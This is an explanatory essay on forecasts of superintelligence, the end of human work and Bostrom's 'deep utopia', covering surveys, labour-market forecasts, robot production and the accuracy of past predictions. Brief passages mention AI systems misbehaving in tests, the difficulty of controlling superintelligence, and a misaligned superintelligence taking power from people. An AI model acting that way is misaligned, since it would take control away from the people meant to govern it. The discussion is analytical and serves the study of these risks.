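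Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the steps separately can easily give the wrong answer, because the same facts affect more than one step. For example, AI research might be equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, the first two steps might each have a 90% chance. If it is hard, their chances might be 50% and 30%. The averages would be 70% and 60%, as before, but the chance that both steps happen would be 48%, not the 42% found by multiplying the averages. With the same allowance for a pause, the chance of superintelligence by 2035 would be 36%.

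The link between progress and a pause lowers the probability instead. A company that announced a working Superhuman AI Researcher would give governments their strongest reason yet to intervene, so a pause is probably more likely when superintelligence is close. If the chance of avoiding a long pause is only 60% once such a system exists, the original 32% falls to 25%.

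## How long after superintelligence could human work stop being needed?

People could go on working for decades after superintelligence arrives, because someone has to build the machines, put them to use and provide an income for the workers they replace. Binder (2026) gives one of the shorter estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He calculates that the economy could give everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is far more sceptical, pointing out that earlier technologies that reshaped the world economy, from domesticated animals to container shipping, each took over fifty years of continuous large-scale use to do it.

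A forecast of "the end of work" can refer to the date when machines could do all the work, when they actually do it, or when people can live without wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly separates AI's capabilities from its deployment and from the transformation of society.

### The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues ask published researchers only when machines *could* do the work. Every time they have run it, they have found a gap of more than sixty years between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations.

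| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The survey's instructions rule out slow adoption as an explanation. They also rule out customers' preference for people, since both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some respondents may have ignored these instructions. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people might think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. However, when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they chose computing and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They do not seem to have been thinking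 mainly of physical trades such as plumbing or electrical work.

Two other differences between the questions may matter. Only the respondents asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

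Occupations can also lag behind tasks for an arithmetical reason. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as a bundle of core tasks, all of which machines must be able to do before they can take over the job. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks spread independently among them, then

chance that machines can do the whole job = β^τ

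If a job has 20 core tasks, the chance that machines can do all of them is 36% when they can do 95% of all tasks, and 82% when they can do 99%. Many jobs could therefore survive until shortly before HLMI. But once machines can do every task, the chance is 100%, so the formula gives no reason for a gap after HLMI.

Other answers in the same survey also conflict with the 2116 date. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. For someone who expects HLMI in 2047, that makes such AI more likely than not by 2077, almost forty years before the forecast date for machines merely being able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own areas had come towards human-level performance. Extrapolating that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years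 forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. It probably comes mostly from how people respond to the two questions, so it is not good evidence of a 69-year delay between superintelligence and the end of work.

### What economists expect by 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked directly about employment. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast what they expected to happen to the American economy, then forecast it again assuming that AI reaches one of three levels by the end of 2030, similar to LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the moderate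 scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

AI has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

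The main measure of work is the labour force participation rate, the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Median forecast for 2050 | Median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% |

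The economists also expect 6% unemployment in 2050 if progress is rapid. With 55% participation, about 52% of adults would be in work, down from about 60% at the start of 2025. An ageing population explains part of the fall. Even in the slow scenario, where AI displaces few workers, the economists expect participation to drop to 59.2%. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-percentage-point gap between the two scenarios, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

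The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full probability distributions for the rapid scenario, the result gave about a 14% chance of a participation rate below 45%, lower than any in modern American records. Tens of millions of people would leave the workforce in that case, but tens of millions would still be in it.

### Why these forecasts clash with early dates for superintelligence

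Lifland and colleagues think an AI able to automate all white-collar work has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, it is hard to see how half of American adults could still have jobs more than twenty years later. The economists' employment forecasts barely depend on how fast they expect AI to progress, so expecting slower progress explains little of the difference. About 40% of the variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 comes from disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.2% comes from disagreement over how likely each level is. Most of the rest comes from the uncertainty each economist expressed.

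These percentages understate the importance of AI progress, since the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One respondent might imagine AI that is slightly better than people in 2030, and another might imagine superintelligence followed by two decades of further invention. Karger and colleagues count both as the rapid scenario, so if the two respondents gave different forecasts because they imagined different AI, they would look like they disagreed about economics.

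In their written reasons, the economists mostly cite history. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they first worked. They also cite the scarcity of energy, chips and data centres, and the possibility that governments will intervene. Displaced workers may also find other jobs. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect care and service occupations to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57%.

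A forecaster who expects superintelligence would reply that electricity spread slowly because companies had to redesign factories around electric motors and train people to use them, whereas an AI worker could do the redesign. Binder therefore expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new kind of machine. He adds that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption hardly matter by comparison.

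The economists' answer is hard to reconcile with the scenario they had to assume. If robots can work in any home as cheaply and reliably as a person by 2030, employers have twenty years to buy them, and care jobs aren't obviously safe unless patients or the law insist on human carers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data the survey showed them. But the AI specialists saw the same scenario and gave almost the same answer, so unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, is unsure about the economic effects. Karger and colleagues report that he and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds that AI able to replace human labour broadly would cause explosive growth by 2100.

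### What has happened to jobs so far

Early employment data do not yet favour either side. Among the studies that Karger and colleagues review, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis found that American employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022, while wages there have not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

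American labour force participation was 62% in February 2026, slightly lower than a year earlier, but an ageing population could easily explain the drop. In 2024, people used generative AI in only about 3% of working hours. These figures are a fair way to check claims that AI had already displaced workers on a large scale by early 2026, but they are little help in judging forecasts about machines that can do a whole job unaided, because employers did not have such machines.

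### How quickly could companies build the robots?

Software alone cannot end the need for work. Karger and colleagues class only about a fifth of the American labour force as business and analytical workers, though many people in the public sector and in services also work at desks. AI can take over desk work wherever there are enough chips to run it, but automating physical work also requires manufacturing robots.

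AI researchers expected manual work to be automated before intellectual work. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast was that machines would be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years and solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics after 27. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems after only about three years, whereas humanoid robots still do little useful work. Dwarkesh Patel bases much of his forecast on that mathematics result. According to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), production of humanoids grew tenfold in 2025, but their real-world use grew by only 10%. At present, the robots' lack of skill is a bigger obstacle than a lack of factories.

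Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine what would happen if robots suddenly became skilled. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach about 75 million in 2031, but they distrust this projection because it starts from so few robots, most of which went to research or marketing. By contrast, output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

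If robots able to do most manual work instead created enormous demand at the end of 2027, manufacturers would first need factories, which take six to nine months to build in China at best and over two years in most Western countries. They would also need reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, so the current supply of suitable reducers is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

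Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two doublings a year. The next table applies the same reasoning to production. It assumes that manufacturers make 5 million humanoids in 2031, the lower end of the plausible range, and that none wear out.

| Time for yearly production to double | Year in which the total passes a billion |
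|---|---|
| Six months | 2035 |
| One year | 2038 |
| Two years | 2043 |

Billions of people do physical work, but a billion robots might be enough to replace them, because a robot that ran all week could cover four 40-hour jobs if it worked at human speed and rarely broke down. Many of the robots would not need to look like people. But market analysts expect much slower growth. Berg Insight forecasts that humanoid shipments will grow by about 64% a year and reach 26 million a year by 2040, I-Connect007 reports. At that rate, manufacturers would have made fewer than 70 million in total by then. The forecast presumably does not assume that superintelligence arrives first.

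Binder considers the whole economy rather than only robots, using official American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If the economy could manufacture its own workers, owners could reinvest much more. Binder finds that physical output could then double about once a year with 2017 production methods. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

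Growth would be slower in the first few years. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so factories might employ more people for a while. Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standards would take over ten times today's physical output, or a little more than three doublings. At 20 months per doubling, that would take five and a half years, so Binder's "decade or so" allows for some delay.

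This calculation shows that a shortage of materials or workers need not prevent very fast growth, but owners and governments might not choose such growth. It also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could control robots well. Even an industrial boom might not end employment. Binder thinks the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, so output could double every year while many people still worked in such jobs.

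Neither analysis includes superintelligence. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. A superintelligence could probably shorten the schedule by designing robots with fewer scarce parts and organising their production better. But it would start with the same factories and power stations, so it is unclear how much time it could save.

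### Living without wages

Even if machines could do all the work, most people might still depend on wages they could no longer earn. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth. Income from capital could in principle support everyone, but most people would own very little capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes how an automated economy could stop drawing on workers' savings to finance its growth while some people still have jobs. Investors would then need workers less, even though those workers would still depend on their wages.

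A government could close the gap by taxing the machines' owners and paying everyone an income. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a modest version, $1,000 a month for every adult. A couple would receive $24,000 a year, compared with a median household income of about $80,600 in 2023. Only 37% of the economists supported it, and their median estimate of the chance that the United States would adopt it by the end of 2026 was below 1%. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would eventually make such a policy inevitable. Binder is less confident about the politics, because governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them.

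When people will no longer need to work depends partly on political choices, and it could be before or after full automation. It could be before if a rich country supported everyone while people still did some of the work, or after if machines did everything but a government refused to share the proceeds.

John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1930, in the essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years and thought people might then work fifteen hours a week. Output per person in Britain and the United States has grown by about as much as he predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than thirty hours a week. People used much of the gain to buy more goods and services instead of taking more time off.

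Keynes's mistake shows that people may not stop working once they can afford the living standards of an earlier generation, but it is less useful as a guide to full automation. Workers since 1930 have been able to choose between income and free time because employers still wanted their labour. Superintelligence with enough robots could remove that choice for most workers. The exceptions would be jobs in which customers insist on a human. People might keep doing those jobs long after machines could do them better, if only to buy things that even a very rich society cannot provide for everyone.

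## Can the arrival of a "deep utopia" itself be forecast?

A date for superintelligence is at best the earliest likely date for deep utopia, and nobody has good evidence about how long the gap between them would be. In his book, Bostrom supposes that people make superintelligence safe, govern it well and use it for good, and that technology then matures. Forecasters can measure progress towards some of these conditions, but others depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

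### The four conditions

Evidence on safety could come from how often AI systems misbehave in tests and how quickly research reduces that misbehavior, but people interpret today's evidence very differently. Patel reports that Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in November about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Paul Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. If they do, extrapolating from human safety research won't give a date, because most of the work would happen in a period unlike any people have observed.

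Christiano also sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the disaster would be permanent, anyone who accepts the 50% and thinks that governance might also fail must give deep utopia a less than even chance of ever arriving, so their forecast has no median arrival date.

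For governance, a forecaster can look at laws, treaties and who controls the computing power, but what governments have done so far is a poor guide to what they would do once superintelligence exists. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, writes that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. A forecast that gives only a year can similarly mislead, because it leaves out the decisions that could change the year.

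Using the wealth well is also a political matter. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a WIRED interview from May 2026, Steven Levy pointed out that the United States is already very rich but has policies that deny services to the poor. He thought people would not share AI's abundance with everyone even if there were enough. Bostrom replied, "You might be right", and said the book starts by supposing that everything goes extremely well. Levy's objection therefore does not refute the book, but it does count against treating economic growth as progress towards deep utopia, because growth figures alone don't show who gets the money.

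Technological maturity is the only one of the four conditions that is mainly technical, yet it may be the hardest to put a date on. It includes technologies that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can list everything that remains to be invented. Suppose it would take a thousand years of research at the present pace. If AI made research ten times as fast, maturity would be a century away, and at a hundred times as fast it would be a decade away. Forecasters have some evidence about how much AI could speed up research, but almost none about how much research maturity would require.

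Forecasters could instead estimate when particular technologies that a plastic world needs will arrive. One is writing knowledge directly into the brain. Hammerton notes that Bostrom analyses its prospects in a five-page handout in the book. But deep utopia would need all of these technologies, so it could not arrive before the last of them.

### What Bostrom has said about timing

Bostrom has been more willing to comment on when superintelligence might arrive. In the summer of 2026, his website described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off", without giving a year or probability. He told Levy that he was a "fretful optimist" and called the end of drudgery a possible emancipation, but they discussed *Deep Utopia* in terms of who would benefit, not when.

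The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that humanity's "very long-term future" may be "relatively easy to predict". One could predict where history ends up in this sense without knowing which century it will happen in. In an earlier paper, Bostrom sorted the possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition, of which only the last resembles deep utopia.

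### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines when people *should* launch superintelligence rather than predicting when they will. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Levy describes the argument as accepting a "small chance" of annihilation, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a "non-zero chance", but the risks in Bostrom's calculations are often far larger.

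In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom later told critics that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the model ignores much that matters.

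His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The table shows the results of applying the rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
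|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is slow, launching is the best choice in the model even at a very high risk, because more people would die during the wait than the research would save. In later versions, Bostrom gives less weight to distant years and to each extra year of an already long life. Both changes usually make the optimal wait longer, while a much better quality of life after the launch makes it shorter.

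He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. So he suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar choice for a single AI company. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but the company's existing systems remain a danger in the meantime.

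Bostrom's model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully, so it has no gap between superintelligence and mature medicine. His simplest result barely depends on the length of that gap. If the new medicine took 40 years to arrive, the break-even risk would still be about 93%, so the model's assumption is not evidence that the gap would be short.

### The replies

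Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now, and measures those mainly by the length and quality of their lives. Most critics object to what this leaves out. In the forum discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also care about their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. The user habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

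Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics, and that governments do in practice favour living citizens over future ones. Habryka replied, and this seems right, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. One commenter reran the model with modest concern for future generations, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, which cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

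The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Under that rule, the launch date would depend on public opinion as well as technology.

Another commenter asked why everyone should expect to get the longer life. If only a tenth of humanity received the treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, the break-even risk on Bostrom's own measure would fall from 97% to 77%. It would fall to 25% if one person in a hundred received the treatment, and to 3% if one in a thousand did. The case for an early launch therefore depends on the same fair distribution that *Deep Utopia* takes for granted.

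Several people also suggested extending life by other means, such as medical research without superintelligence or preserving people's brains after death. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer.

### Reasons for a short gap, or an endless one

The main reason to expect a short gap is that a superintelligence would take over the research. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) predicted that it would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". Dario Amodei has a similar but more limited idea, which Häggström describes as the centre of Amodei's vision: a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. But Amodei calls his picture of a good outcome "guesses". Even a century of progress might also leave technology far from mature.

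Greater intelligence alone can't make some of the work go much faster. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. A superintelligence might replace some trials with accurate simulations, but it would first have to show that the simulations were reliable. Companies would also need time to build the robots and factories.

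Other obstacles, such as who owns the AI, could make the gap permanent. In the forum discussion, the user cousin_it feared that powerful people would align the AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter replied that there is no economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better. That removes one motive for oppression, but a wish for status could remain. An unfair distribution could also last much longer than in the past if the owners no longer needed anyone else's labour or loyalty.

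Governments could also refuse to let anyone build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, and finds that self-interest can lead both to pause if each thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent, especially if it were enforced worldwide. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay if several groups could build the technology.

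Losing control of a superintelligence would prevent a deep utopia even if people survived. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but the survivors would not govern.

Finally, people may still want some things done by other people. If deep utopia is defined strictly, it might never fully arrive, because human effort has a practical use as long as anyone wants a human priest or nurse. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, and with enough of them the same world would count as a deep utopia. Today's preferences are weak evidence either way, because nobody has yet had to choose between a person and a machine that is better at everything. Many people might also refuse to have their bodies or minds altered. Unless they voted to ban the technology for everyone, the world could still be plastic, because that requires only that people *can* reshape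 themselves.

### Has anyone dated it?

There seems to be no forecast of any quality for when deep utopia might arrive. AI Impacts' survey goes no further than full automation of labour, and the AI Futures Model stops at superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts come closest, giving an average 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to the rise of humans. But the scale they used measures only the size of the impact, so a catastrophe could also qualify.

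Forecasters could at least predict when parts of a deep utopia will arrive. They could estimate when death rates at every age will fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, as Bostrom's model assumes, or when some country will first pay all its adults enough to live comfortably without working. Official statistics could settle both questions. It is harder to think of a statistic that would show that human effort no longer served any practical purpose.

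## How accurate have such forecasts been, and how wide is the uncertainty?

Twentieth-century researchers who predicted human-level AI expected it far too soon. More recently, most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated its progress. Neither record shows how accurate forecast dates for superintelligence are likely to be. The most detailed forecast, by the AI Futures Project, has moved from 2027 into the 2030s and back again in less than two years.

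### Early predictions that came too soon

The website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists the best-known failed forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", which is close to the modern idea of full automation of labour. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated exponential growth, as many forecasters do now, and expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

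The archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. It also counts I. J. Good's forecast as a failure, although Good wrote only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. Even if a forecaster is right to give each of many events a 60% chance, about four in ten of them won't happen.

In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed.

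Two of the main recent surveys fit the same pattern, each putting advanced AI 24 years away. In 2023, AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence in 2047. In 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel put AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The surveys used different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast doesn't fit the pattern. Its forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year, soon enough for people to check.

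### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because they give numbers and near dates. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 81% |
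| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

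Forecasts that looked further ahead did worse. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. As a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), he had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had expected 75% by 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

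Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can therefore look stuck near zero shortly before they climb quickly.

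The LEAP experts also underestimated progress in programming. In November and December 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

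One reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. But Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts still seem to have been much too cautious.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year.

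The ledger seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic because it counts anything late as a miss, while Todd measures how late they were. Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The ledger's five predictions are also too few to give a reliable success rate. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a larger sample of 69 forecasts, nearly all for the following year. By its own grading, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

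### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest surprise was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before AI. That gives forecasters very little history to use, as the interviewer notes in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

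Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. In 2025 LEAP asked its experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

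OpenAI's AI solved the first, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

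The LEAP experts' 10% forecast was not necessarily bad, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But someone who gave 50% considered the outcome five times as likely, which is a reason to trust that person more on similar questions. The errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are further evidence of the same kind. Together, the three errors are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because they all involve answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved unusually fast at such work.

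Small differences in wording can also decide whether a forecast counts as correct. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and its proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude and because journals can take years to review a long proof.

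### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario's numerical predictions and found that, overall, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading companies. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

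In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. At 75%, the transition would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028, and at 90%, from March 2027 to spring 2028. These dates all assume a constant pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates for 65% moved to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

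The grade depends heavily on how the group calculated it. Averaging categories of predictions gives 65%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on a published graph that contained an error. AI's help to programmers fell behind schedule mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

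A scenario is also not meant to be right in every detail. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the group chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in specifics it considered unlikely. He thought the group had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop. A story that depended on ten independent choices, each 70% likely, would have only about a 3% chance of coming true in full.

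### How the dates have moved

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, as the AI Futures Project has reconstructed them. Some of the older medians are rough conversions from forecasts of related events.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
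| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. When the group released its new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project said that its dates were only slightly earlier and that better modelling had made it "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

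Newspapers made the January delay look larger than it was by comparing the old mode, 2027, with a later median or model output. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027. The new model's website also showed results from Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's view.

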